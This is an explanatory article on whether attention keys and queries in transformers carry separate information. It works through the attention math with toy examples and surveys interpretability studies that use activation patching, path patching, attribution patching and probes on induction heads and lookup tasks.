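# Do attention keys and queries play separate roles in transformers?

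## What are keys and queries, and what would it mean for their roles to be separate?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of positions in parallel. Each position holds a token (a word or a piece of one) in a language model, or a small patch of an image in a vision model. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. For every position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To gather information for one position, the head compares that position's query with the keys of the positions available to it. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to the corresponding value.

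A common account treats attention as a lookup. A position's key serves as an address, holding the information a head uses to find that position, and a query serves as a request, holding the information that determines which addresses score highly. In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) describes keys as addresses and values as the content stored there. The key matrix extracts the role a token plays, such as subject or object, and the query matrix determines which roles a position looks up. Dhayalkar offers this as a conceptual proposal, without experiments, and concedes that real heads often mix several functions. Experiments could test whether keys and queries play these separate roles in trained models, but only after "separate" is defined.

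### From the residual stream to an attention weight

A transformer maintains a vector at each token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

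Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters a head. Leaving aside biases and normalisation, the head computes

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

where training sets the three matrices, which then stay the same for every position and every input. The position whose query is in use is the asking position. A position whose key meets that query, and whose value the head may read, is an attended position. For asking position $i$ and attended position $j$ the score is

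$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

with $d_k$ the number of entries in a key. Queries and keys must have the same length, because the dot product pairs their entries one by one; values may have another. A softmax turns the scores of one asking position into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The head then averages the values with these weights and adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$, where $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix.

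Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced this design in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their smaller model had 512 entries in the residual stream, eight heads per layer and 64 entries per key. They divided the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients are extremely small. Dot products tend to be larger when the vectors have more entries. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. In the part of the network that generates text, they also added a mask that sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so each position can read only itself and earlier positions.

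Suppose three positions have the keys (4,0,0,0), (0,4,0,0) and (0,0,4,0), and the query at the current position is (2,0,0,0). The dot products are 8, 0 and 0. Dividing by the square root of 4 gives scores of 4, 0 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of about 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018. The head's output is therefore made up almost entirely of the first position's value. The query's direction determines which position gets the most weight, and its length affects how large that weight is. Halving the query to (1,0,0,0), for example, lowers the first weight to about 0.79.

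Elhage and colleagues divide a head into two parts. The query-key circuit, made of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, produces the attention weights. The output-value circuit, made of $W_V$ and $W_O$, determines what an attended position contributes once the head reads it. The algebra guarantees this division: for given weights, the output is a weighted sum of values, whatever produced the weights. Queries and keys, however, both belong to the query-key circuit, and there the algebra joins them. Substituting the definitions into the score gives

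$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

so only the product of the two matrices matters, and a program could compute the whole attention pattern without ever forming a query or a key. It would be slow, but the result would be the same, which is one reason for caution about reading either vector alone.

Evidence that routing and content are separate therefore doesn't show that keys and queries are separate. For example, *Objects as Addresses* (2026) tested eight pretrained vision transformers by comparing pairs of patches from one object with pairs from two objects of the same category, such as two zebras, at matched distances and directions. The best measure built on queries and keys scored .62 to .81, depending on the model, at ranking same-object pairs above the others, where .5 is chance. Similarity between the residual streams scored only .55 to .63. Values, by contrast,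 were the better guide to category. This is strong evidence for a division between where a head reads and what it moves, but it groups queries and keys together as routing and leaves open whether their roles are separate.

### Where the lookup picture comes from

Fleuret's lecture notes, *Attention Mechanisms*, explain that the terms "key" and "query" come from key-value dictionaries. Such a dictionary stores each object under a key, and a query retrieves the objects whose keys match it. Attention is a soft version of this lookup that returns a weighted average instead of a single object.

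Fleuret traces the terms to *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014), which attached an external memory to a neural network. The memory is a matrix with one row per location. A controller network outputs a vector, the system measures its similarity to every row, and a softmax turns the similarities into reading weights. Graves and colleagues call this content-based addressing. Its advantage is that the controller can retrieve an exact stored item by producing only an approximation of part of it. They contrast it with addressing by location, which suits cases where the content is arbitrary. For example, a procedure that multiplies x by y must find x whatever its value.

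They also observed that addressing by content is more general than addressing by location, because the content of a memory location can include information about where it is. Transformers depend on this, because the formulas above don't take order into account. A key can reflect a token's position only if something adds that information to the residual stream or to the comparison itself. Fleuret shows this with a toy task in which a small network must average the heights of the two leftmost shapes in a signal, and of the two rightmost. A network with an attention layer did badly at this until he appended a binary code for position to the input.

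The 2014 system used each memory row both for comparison with the emitted vector and as the returned result. Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling*, separated these two uses in a recurrent language model. They argued that the model's output vector had to predict the next word, serve as a key and store content for later use. Dividing the vector into a key and a value lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 82.0 to 78.2 on Wikipedia text, and adding a third part reserved for prediction lowered it to 75.8. A much simpler model, which concatenated a few recent outputs and had no attention, reached 75.9, so the gain is weak evidence that the separation improved lookup as such. The design had no separate query. It compared the current step's key vector with the key vectors of earlier steps, applying a different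 learned matrix to each side.

The transformer gave the query its own projection. In the translation model of Vaswani and colleagues, some layers take their queries from the sentence the model is writing and their keys and values from the sentence it is translating, so the architecture itself gives queries and keys different roles. The model's other attention layers use self-attention, the usual form in language models. In self-attention, every position has both a query and a key, and the head computes both from the same residual stream. Any difference in what they carry must therefore come from the learned matrices.

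### Three claims behind one word

The statement that keys and queries play separate roles can mean any of these:

- (a) The architecture computes two vectors with two matrices.
- (b) The two vectors carry different kinds of information.
- (c) An experimenter can change each side alone, with the predicted effect on what the head reads.

Claim (a) describes the standard design, so only (b) and (c) need to be tested by experiment. Claim (a) would hold for almost anything that training might put into the matrices, even if the key and query vectors ended up with much the same mixture of information.

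*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the plainest statement of what (b) would look like. The paper studies Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input). Each image was a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and the questions took the form "What is the letter inside the star?" The paper likens the queries to the instruction "I need to look for stars" and the keys of the image to the label "I am the panel with the star". Both vectors concern stars, but the key describes a panel and the query describes the question. On this account, the key would be the same whichever shape the question named, and the query would be the same wherever the star was.

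The causal mask accounts for some of this division. When a story precedes a question, the keys of the story's tokens cannot depend on the question, because information cannot flow from later positions to earlier ones. Those keys can only hold addresses prepared before the question appears, so it would be unsurprising to find no trace of the request in them. When the question comes first, or when a vision encoder has no mask, the architecture does not keep the request out of the keys, and claim (b) could be false.

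Claim (c) is about cause and effect. In the three-position example, replacing the query (2,0,0,0) with (0,2,0,0) moves the weight of 0.965 to the second position. Keeping the original query and swapping the first two keys does the same. The weights at this asking position are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from its attention pattern whether the query or the keys changed. The two changes differ in their wider effects, because a query affects only the weights of its own asking position, while a key affects the weights of every position that can read it.

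The formula guarantees that changing either the queries or the keys can change the scores, so experiments need to test whether a change with a known meaning has the effect that meaning predicts. Gandikota and colleagues copied queries or keys from a donor run, with its own image and question, into a recipient run. Suppose the recipient's question names the star and the donor's names the heart. With the donor's queries in eight selected heads, the model should give the letter inside the heart in the recipient's image, and it did so in 81.0% of cases. With the donor's image keys in eight selected heads, the model should attend to the panel where the star was in the donor's image and give the letter in that panel of the recipient's image. It did so in 83.1% of cases. Neither run would give either of these answers without the intervention, so the results are hard to explain as copied answers.

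(b) can hold without (c). Suppose the query in the example were (2,0,0,7). A researcher could read the 7 out of the vector and might find that it tracks some property of the text, but the 7 would not change the weights, because all three keys have a zero in the fourth place. A query or key can therefore contain information that plays no part in the match. The reverse is also possible, since a head may respond to a new query just as predicted even when that query carries much more than the request.

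### Why separate cannot mean unrelated

Suppose the query is (0,0,0,2). All three scores are then 0, every weight is one third, and the head favors no position. A query can favor one position over another only if it has a nonzero component along a direction in which their keys differ. Queries and keys therefore need some overlap for attention to be selective, and this overlap does not count against separate roles.

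In language models, the overlap can arise because the key and the query contain copies of the same reference information. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern in models answering questions about short stories. One copy goes to the token that holds the needed content and forms part of the key there. The other goes to the later token where that content is needed and forms the query. The copies don't have to be identical, as long as they have a high dot product after the key matrix transforms one and the query matrix transforms the other. The same information can therefore play either role, depending on which token holds it and which matrix transforms it.

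A key also does not have to describe the token at its own position. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after the text *Anna Oslo*, a later *Anna* can lead a model to *Oslo* because an earlier layer has brought information about *Anna* into the key at *Oslo*.

### Words that change sides

Papers do not use the terms "key" and "query" consistently, so a reader who relies on titles will sometimes mistake a result about keys for one about queries, or the reverse. It is safer to go by where the information is located. Whatever a paper calls it, information at the position that is attending works through the query, and information at a position being attended to works through the key.

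Prakash and colleagues put the address on the key side and call its counterpart on the query side a pointer. Cheng and colleagues also use "address" for what the key holds. Graves and colleagues, in older work, used "key vector" for the vector that the controller emits to search the memory, which would now be called a query.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, use the word "address" for the query side. They studied hybrid models, in which recurrent or linear-attention layers replace most of the attention layers and compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size. Each prompt gave a small dictionary with entries such as mango=wood and then asked for one entry. In Qwen3.5-9B, the request for that entry is built by three linear-attention layers just before the attention layer that performs the lookup, which Zeng and colleagues call the Address block. When they copied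 this block's output at the final token from one prompt into another, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of pairs. Copying the output at the positions of the dictionary failed. In this work, "key" can mean either the dictionary word, such as mango, or the attention vector.

*Objects as Addresses* defines the "attention address" of an image patch as the average location of the places it attends to, weighted by attention. This address results from comparing a query with keys, so it is not itself a key or a query. The paper also defines a "spatial request", which is the part of the query that would steer attention across the image if the keys carried only their usual spatial pattern.

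Another misleading term is "retrieval key", which *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) uses for the content of a query. The paper's problems take two steps. For example, the prompt says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then asks where the ball is. The model must first work out Alice, whom the question does not mention, and then use her name to find the garden. Alice is the retrieval key. The model holds this information at the final token, which is the asking position, and an attention layer there matches it against the facts earlier in the prompt.

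## How can the key side and the query side be tested apart?

Activation patching is the most direct way to find out whether an experimenter can change each side alone. A researcher runs a model on two prompts, saves an internal activation from one run (the donor run) and copies it into the other (the recipient run). The model then computes everything after that point as usual. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, define the effect of replacing an activation $n$ as the change in some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer:

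$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}(\text{recipient run with } n \text{ from the donor}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{recipient run})$$

If the two prompts differ in only one way and the patch changes the answer, the activation carries that difference in a form that the rest of the model uses.

### Patching inside a head

Replacing the residual stream at a position is too coarse for this purpose, because it changes the query, the key and the value together. The patch has to act inside the head:

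- A query patch replaces the query at one asking position and keeps the recipient's keys and values. It tests what the head is looking for.
- A key patch compares the recipient's query with the donor's keys and keeps the recipient's values. It tests the information by which the head finds a position.
- A value patch keeps the recipient's attention weights and changes only what the head reads. Gandikota and colleagues do this by adding $\sum_j A_{ij}(v_j^{\text{donor}} - v_j)$ to the head's output.

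Many experiments instead replace a head's whole output, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* does. This works well for finding out which heads matter. But the output is $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, which depends on the queries, keys and values together, so the effect of a successful patch could come from any of them.

Patching the attention pattern separates the effect of the values from that of the queries and keys, but it doesn't separate queries from keys. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, began with this kind of patching. In their prompts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After an instruction to swap the items in R and S, the model has to predict what Box R now contains. They copied the attention patterns of a group of heads at the final token from a donor prompt, in which the answer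 was at a different position, into a recipient prompt. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised the logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token) of *rabbit*, the object at that position in the recipient prompt, by 6.79. When the donor differed only in its objects, the logit of the donor's object rose by just 0.26. These heads therefore help determine which position the model reads the answer from. But the donor's pattern could have differed because of its queries, its keys or both, so Oh and Demberg then changed queries and keys directly.

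### Tracing what feeds a query or a key

Patching a query shows what the query does, but not which earlier part of the model supplied its information. To find that part, researchers use path patching, which changes only what one component sends to one chosen input of another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced the method in a study of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a shop, and John hands a drink to someone. The text stops just before the recipient's name, and the model should continue with *Mary*.

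Wang and colleagues had already found heads at the final token that attend to *Mary* and copy the name into the output. To find out what determines where these heads attend, they took the output of each earlier head from a sentence with three unrelated names and fed it only into the copying heads' queries. Four earlier heads stood out because patching them reduced the model's preference for *Mary* over *John*. They didn't run the same test on the keys, reasoning that *Mary* comes early in the sentence, so its key probably holds little that is specific to the task. The causal mask makes this plausible, but the experiment shows only that the queries matter, and the keys may contribute too.

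*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to test whole hypotheses about which routes matter. The experimenter feeds unrelated text through all the other routes. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change.

Induction heads continue a sequence that has appeared before, as when a second *Anna* leads a model back to *Oslo*. In the simplest account, the query holds the current token, the key holds the token before the attended position, and the value holds the attended token itself. In tests on a two-layer model, the query part of this account explained 48.7% of the induction heads' effect, the key part 53.3% and the value part 64.1%. All three together explained only 28.2%.

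Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then allowed information about the relevant token to reach the induction heads through first-layer heads as well. The query part rose to 72.6% and the value part to 86.2%, but the key part rose only to 55.8%, which suggests that the keys also depend on tokens further back. The joint figure was 48.6%, still lower than any of the three. Claims about both the key and query sides need an experiment that changes both, because testing one input at a time doesn't show how the errors combine.

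### The crossed design

A simple patching experiment succeeds when the recipient gives the donor's answer. That result is hard to interpret because the patch could have moved the request, the location of the answer or the answer itself. In a crossed design, the donor and recipient differ in both the request and the layout, so each possibility would produce a different answer.

Gandikota and colleagues built their image experiments this way. Suppose the recipient's image shows a star, a heart, a circle and a square, in that order, containing the letters A, B, C and E. Its question asks for the letter in the star. The donor's image shows a circle, a square, a star and a heart, containing F, G, H and K, and its question asks for the letter in the heart. The possible outcomes are:

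| What the patch moves | What determines the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The star's place in the recipient's image | A |
| The request, through the queries | The heart's place in the recipient's image | B |
| The layout, through the image keys | The star's place in the donor's image | C |
| Both, or a location already worked out | The heart's place in the donor's image | E |
| The donor's final answer | The letter the donor run would give | K |

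In the third and fourth rows, the place comes from the donor, but later heads still read the letter from the recipient's image. Gandikota and colleagues kept a pair of runs only if all five letters differed and the model answered both original questions correctly.

The fourth row can reveal when a patch moves more than it should. When Gandikota and colleagues patched the queries of eight selected heads, the model usually gave the answer expected from the donor's request, but in 8.1% of cases it gave the letter at the donor's location. Some of these heads sit in layers where the model has already begun to work out the location, so their queries carry part of the result as well as the request. The researchers then ranked the heads by how much more their queries moved the request than the location. When they patched the queries of the top 128 heads, 16 times as many as before, the model gave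 the answer expected from the request in 94.5% of cases and never gave the letter at the donor's location.

### Why the two effects do not add up

The three-position example illustrates the crossed design. The keys are (4,0,0,0), (0,4,0,0) and (0,0,4,0), and the query is (2,0,0,0). To move the query to the second address, we replace it with (0,2,0,0).

| Change | Scores at positions 1, 2 and 3 | Position with most weight |
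|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Move the query to the second address | 0, 4, 0 | 2 |
| Exchange the first two keys | 0, 4, 0 | 2 |
| Do both | 4, 0, 0 | 1 |

As before, either change alone moves attention to position 2. Making both changes returns it to position 1, because the query now matches the second address, which is now at position 1.

A short derivation explains the cancellation. Write $\Delta q$ for the change in the query and $\Delta k_j$ for the change in the key at position $j$. Multiplying out $(q + \Delta q) \cdot (k_j + \Delta k_j)$ and subtracting the original product gives the change in score:

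$$\Delta s_j = \frac{\Delta q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \frac{q \cdot \Delta k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \frac{\Delta q \cdot \Delta k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The first term is the effect of changing only the query, the second is the effect of changing only the key, and the third is an interaction that appears only when both change. For position 1, $\Delta q$ is (−2,2,0,0) and $\Delta k_1$ is (−4,4,0,0), so the terms are −4, −4 and +8, and the score stays at 4. For position 2, the terms are +4, +4 and −8.

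Without the interaction, changing both sides would give scores of −4, 8 and 0, and attention would concentrate on position 2 even more than after either change alone. A head with no interaction would respond to a new query in the same way wherever the addresses were, so it would have a fixed bias toward certain positions instead of performing a lookup.

Experiments should test whether the key side and the query side can be controlled separately. Changing either side alone should give the answer predicted by what that side carries, and changing both should give the answer predicted by the new request and the new layout together. Experiments should not require additive independence, in which the effect of changing one side does not depend on the state of the other. Even a perfect lookup has a large interaction between the two sides, so finding one is not evidence against separate roles.

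Oh and Demberg tested for this cancellation. They assumed that the model gives each box and its contents a shared internal tag, or binding ID. For each ID, they separately averaged the queries that retrieve it and the keys that carry it, then used the differences between IDs to shift a query or a key from one ID to another. Shifting either side alone should redirect attention, and shifting both should undo the redirection. Shifting both did undo it in Gemma 2 9B, but much of the redirection remained in two Llama models.

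The three-term formula is exact only for scores. The softmax and the layers after it add further interactions. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Vaidyanathan et al., 2026) reports that patching estimates contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

### What can go wrong with a patch

Many language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If the donor and recipient vectors come from different positions, patching after the rotation also copies the donor's position, while patching before it keeps the recipient's. Gandikota and colleagues patched queries after the rotation, but their prompts matched token by token, so each query's angle was the same in both runs.

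Some models also normalise queries before comparing them with keys. An experimenter who replaces a whole vector can patch before or after this step with the same result, but the order matters when adding a direction to the vector, because normalising afterwards also rescales the rest of it.

Another complication is that four heads in Qwen3-VL-8B share each set of keys, so overwriting those keys would change what all four attend to. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recomputed the scores of one head at a time, using its own query and the donor's image keys, while the other three kept the original keys.

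The size of an effect means little without a comparison. In Llama 3.1 8B, Oh and Demberg's query shift raised the output margin in favor of the predicted answer by 0.83, but a shift of the same length in a random direction raised it by 1.02, so the first increase is not by itself evidence that the queries carry the binding ID. The choice of heads also needs a control, because a search over many heads will turn up some that work by chance. Gandikota and colleagues ranked all 1,152 heads on one set of image pairs, used a second set to choose how many heads to use, and reported results on a third. They also repeated each patch with random heads from the same layers.

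*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) controls for token identity by also patching from a shuffled donor, which follows the same rule as the normal donor but contains different random tokens. If the patch still works, the activation must carry something that doesn't depend on the particular tokens.

When a patch changes the input to a whole attention layer, some of its effect may bypass the layer's heads, because the residual stream also carries the change forward directly. Kale and colleagues checked for this by holding every head in the layer at the output it had in the recipient run before the patch. Any effect that remained must have bypassed those heads. In one of their models, part of the effect remained because a later attention layer could still use the changed information.

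A patch can also create an internal state that the model would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common across many different intervention methods. It distinguishes harmless cases from what it calls pernicious ones, in which the unusual state changes what the experiment can reveal about how the model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had described how replacing only part of an activation can produce the expected answer by switching on a normally dormant pathway. Researchers still disagree about how common this is. To make such failures easier to study, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect on the ordinary test prompts, then checks which methods detect interventions that work through the wrong route.

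Whole-vector patches between well-matched runs reduce this risk but don't remove it. The model really computed the donor's query, but the patch pairs it with keys from another run. In the image task, a researcher could at least run the model on the recipient's image with the donor's question and compare the resulting query with the patched one.

### Why gradient estimates miss queries and keys

Each patch needs its own run of the model, and a large model has too many activations to test one by one. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers therefore often start with attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient:

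$$\hat{I}(n) = (n_{\text{donor}} - n_{\text{recipient}})^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every activation in the model. The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate as at the starting point. This assumption fails for queries and keys when the softmax is saturated, meaning that one position already has nearly all the weight and small changes in score barely change it.

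In the three-position example, moving the query from (2,0,0,0) to (0,2,0,0) lowers the first weight from 0.965 to 0.018, but the gradient predicts a fall of only about 0.20. If the query is twice as long, the first weight starts above 0.999. Moving this query to the second address shifts almost all the attention from the first position to the second, but the gradient predicts a fall of less than 0.01, so a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the query was irrelevant.

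AtP\* fixes the problem by computing this one step exactly. For a query, it combines the donor's query with the recipient's keys, runs the softmax again and multiplies the true change in each attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. For a key, it does the same at every position that can attend to it. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In a test on Pythia-12B, the plain estimate missed many important queries and keys, and this correction accounted for most of the improvement.

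Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that such local repairs are incomplete, because most of the error comes from the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. They found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched neuron itself, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Their correction, which accounts for the whole network's curvature, reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. The curvature comparison shows that a corrected estimate can still be wrong, but because it concerns neurons in feed-forward layers, it doesn't show that the softmax correction is unnecessary for queries and keys. Kramár and colleagues use their estimates only to decide which components to patch first, and then run the real patches.

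### Why a probe is not enough

An easier way to study a key or a query is to train a probe, a simple model that tries to predict some property of the input from the vector. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the head may not use it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies this difference in small transformers with two layers and one head per layer.

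They trained the models on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A model might track the depth of nesting (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example), the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms, and the position of the matching opening bracket, which determines the correct answer. Probes partly recovered depth and distance, with predictions that correlated with the true values at 0.67 and 0.35 respectively. The position of the matching bracket was visible in the second layer's attention pattern, which gave that bracket about 98% of the weight or more.

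Sharma and colleagues then tested which of these the models used. Removing the directions the probe had identified for depth left accuracy unchanged in the harder versions of the task. Removing eight directions for distance lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, whereas removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. But when they stopped the head from attending to the matching bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random position instead.

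Blocking attention shows that the match between query and key is necessary, but not what each side contributes. Sharma and colleagues come closer in an appendix, where they translated the probe's directions into the spaces of queries and keys, removed them there and recomputed the attention weights. The weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. Removing the directions from the queries alone or from the keys alone also caused large drops.

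This complicates the claim that the models don't use the decodable information. A likely reason for the difference is that the probes read the residual stream after the final layer. Attention has already been computed by then, so removing the same directions there could not affect the match. However, the paper reports no random removal of the same size for the query and key test, and random removals did a great deal of damage in the residual stream. The experiment shows that both sides contribute to the match, but it gives little reason to think that these particular directions are special, or that they carry depth or distance in a form the head uses.

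Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a similar gap in arithmetic. Their transformers received a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and had to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B. The standard method divides N by $B^D$. A probe at the D token could recover this quotient almost perfectly, though it could also recover much of it in untrained networks. They then replaced the keys and values that the answer tokens read from the D token with those from a donor that differed in one input. When the donor differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed, even though the quotient did. When it differed only in D, the model gave the donor's answer in 99.8% of cases. The answer tokens therefore used the digit position from the D token, not the quotient. Because the patch moved keys and values together, the experiment can't show whether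 D acted as an address, as content or as both.

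## What do keys encode about the position they belong to?

The simplest case of a key that describes something other than its own token occurs in induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in small two-layer transformers. Given the tokens A B … A, an induction head at the second A has to find B. It can't search for B directly, because the model has yet to predict B, so it looks for a position whose key shows that the previous token was A.

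### How an induction head finds its position

The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The first attends from each token to the one before it and adds information about that earlier token to the residual stream. When the second head computes its keys, each key then reflects the preceding token. For the text *Anna Oslo Ben Rome Anna*, the second head has the following keys and values:

| Position | Token | What the key exposes | What the value supplies |
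|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | Whatever came before | Anna |
| 2 | Oslo | Anna | Oslo |
| 3 | Ben | Oslo | Ben |
| 4 | Rome | Ben | Rome |
| 5 | Anna | Rome | Anna |

The query at position 5 holds *Anna*. It matches the key at position 2, so the head copies *Oslo*. The first *Anna* doesn't match, even though it is the same word, because its key encodes what came before it.

The algebra makes the two possible matches explicit. Write $W_V'$ and $W_O'$ for the value and output matrices of the first head. If that head attends only to the previous token, it adds $W_O' W_V' x_{j-1}$ to the residual stream at position $j$. Leaving aside position encoding and anything the first layer adds at the asking position, the second head's score is

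$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j + x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_O' W_V'\, x_{j-1}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The first term compares the current token with the attended token. The second, which induction heads depend on, compares the current token with the one before the attended token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the earlier head's output enters through the key. They found that the eigenvalues of the second term's matrix were overwhelmingly positive, as expected if the matrix matches each token with itself. Induction heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help.

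Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, connected induction heads with in-context learning, the way a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text. They measured this as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their main observation was that induction heads emerge during a distinct phase of training, just as in-context learning sharply improves. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers tested the connection by setting the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting synthetic sequences, while a model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little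 difference.

Removing a head shows that the model needs it, but not what its keys contain. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a second circuit with the same behavior, in which an earlier head at the second *Anna* finds the first *Anna* by comparing the tokens themselves and copies its position into the residual stream. The induction head uses that position to form a query that matches the key at the next position, *Oslo*. That key encodes only where *Oslo* is and needs no information about *Anna*. Both circuits produce *Oslo*, so an experimenter has to intervene on the key to find out which one a model uses.

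### Restoring a single key

Cheng and colleagues did this in hybrid models, where the two stages of the circuit are in different kinds of layer. Recurrent or sliding-window layers (attention layers that can read only a few recent tokens) prepare each position, and a full-attention layer then searches over all of them. The prompts had the form A B … C D … A, as in the example with *Anna* and *Ben*. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the right value minus the logit of the other one.

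They first disrupted the information at *Oslo* about the preceding token, which lowered the margin. They then restored one undamaged vector inside the attention layer, left everything else damaged, and measured how much of the margin returned.

| Model | Margin lost | Regained by restoring the key | By restoring the value | By restoring the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent hybrid, 79 million parameters | 2.71 | 2.68 | 0.06 or less | 0.00 |
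| Recurrent hybrid, 318 million parameters | 2.22 | 1.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 | 1.42 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Cheng and colleagues trained the first two models, while Qwen3.5-4B is a released model. The gain for the 318-million-parameter model is a sum over two attention layers. The zeros for the query are not very informative, because the damage was at an earlier position and there was little in the query to repair. The comparison between key and value is much stronger evidence, because both vectors at *Oslo* come from the same damaged residual stream, but only restoring the key brought the margin back. Restoring the key at some other position didn't help, and in the smallest model it lowered the margin by a further 1.34.

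In these models, the information about *Anna* affects recall through the key at *Oslo*. But in a small hybrid with a strong recurrent memory, recall was 97.7% accurate, and disrupting the predecessor information at the source had no effect. The recurrent layer supplied the answer directly, so accurate recall alone doesn't show that a model has built keys that encode the preceding token.

### When the previous token is not enough

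In *Anna chose Oslo* and *Ben chose Rome*, the same word comes before both cities. If each city's key encoded only *chose*, the head would have no basis for attending to one city more than the other.

Cheng and colleagues deliberately created this kind of competition. They took a small model that could find a label by matching an exact adjective and retrained only the adjectives' embeddings until *pleasant* would also find the label attached to *wonderful*. They then tested it on prompts in which one record contained the exact adjective and the others contained adjectives of the same category with conflicting labels. With 15 such competitors, accuracy was 20.8%. The competitors' keys caused the errors. Replacing them with keys from another category raised accuracy to 100%, while replacing the competitors' values left it at 21.0%. Putting conflicting keys into a prompt without conflicts lowered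 accuracy from 100% to 21.1%.

Earlier context can settle such a competition if it reaches the key. Cheng and colleagues built a model with one local layer and one attention layer that could attend only to the answer positions. Each prompt had four records, made from two people and two categories, with a name two, three or four tokens before each answer. Accuracy was between 49% and 50% when the local layer's window was too short to include the name, and 100% when it was long enough.

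If no name reaches any key or value, swapping the two names in a prompt leaves the attention layer's keys, values and query unchanged, so the layer must give the same answer to both versions. The right answers differ, so the model can be right on at most one of the two, which explains the figure of one half.

In a model that had the link from the name to the answer's position, cutting it brought accuracy back down to about 50%. Restoring the clean key then returned accuracy to 100%, while restoring the clean value had no effect. Without the name, the model usually chose the wrong person's record within the right category, and without the word just before the answer, it usually chose a record from the wrong category. One key can therefore hold both pieces of context, with the name helping the model find the right person and the preceding word helping it find the right category.

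The layers below a key determine how far back its information can come from. A sliding-window layer with a window of $W$ tokens can carry information forward by up to $W-1$ positions, so $L$ such layers in a row can carry it forward by at most $L(W-1)$. With three layers and a window of two, the limit is three positions. This limit was tested in a 79-million-parameter model of this design, in the layers before the first full-attention layer. Changing the token three positions back measurably affected the current position, but changing the token four positions back had no effect. Recurrent layers have no such fixed limit, because their state persists from token to token.

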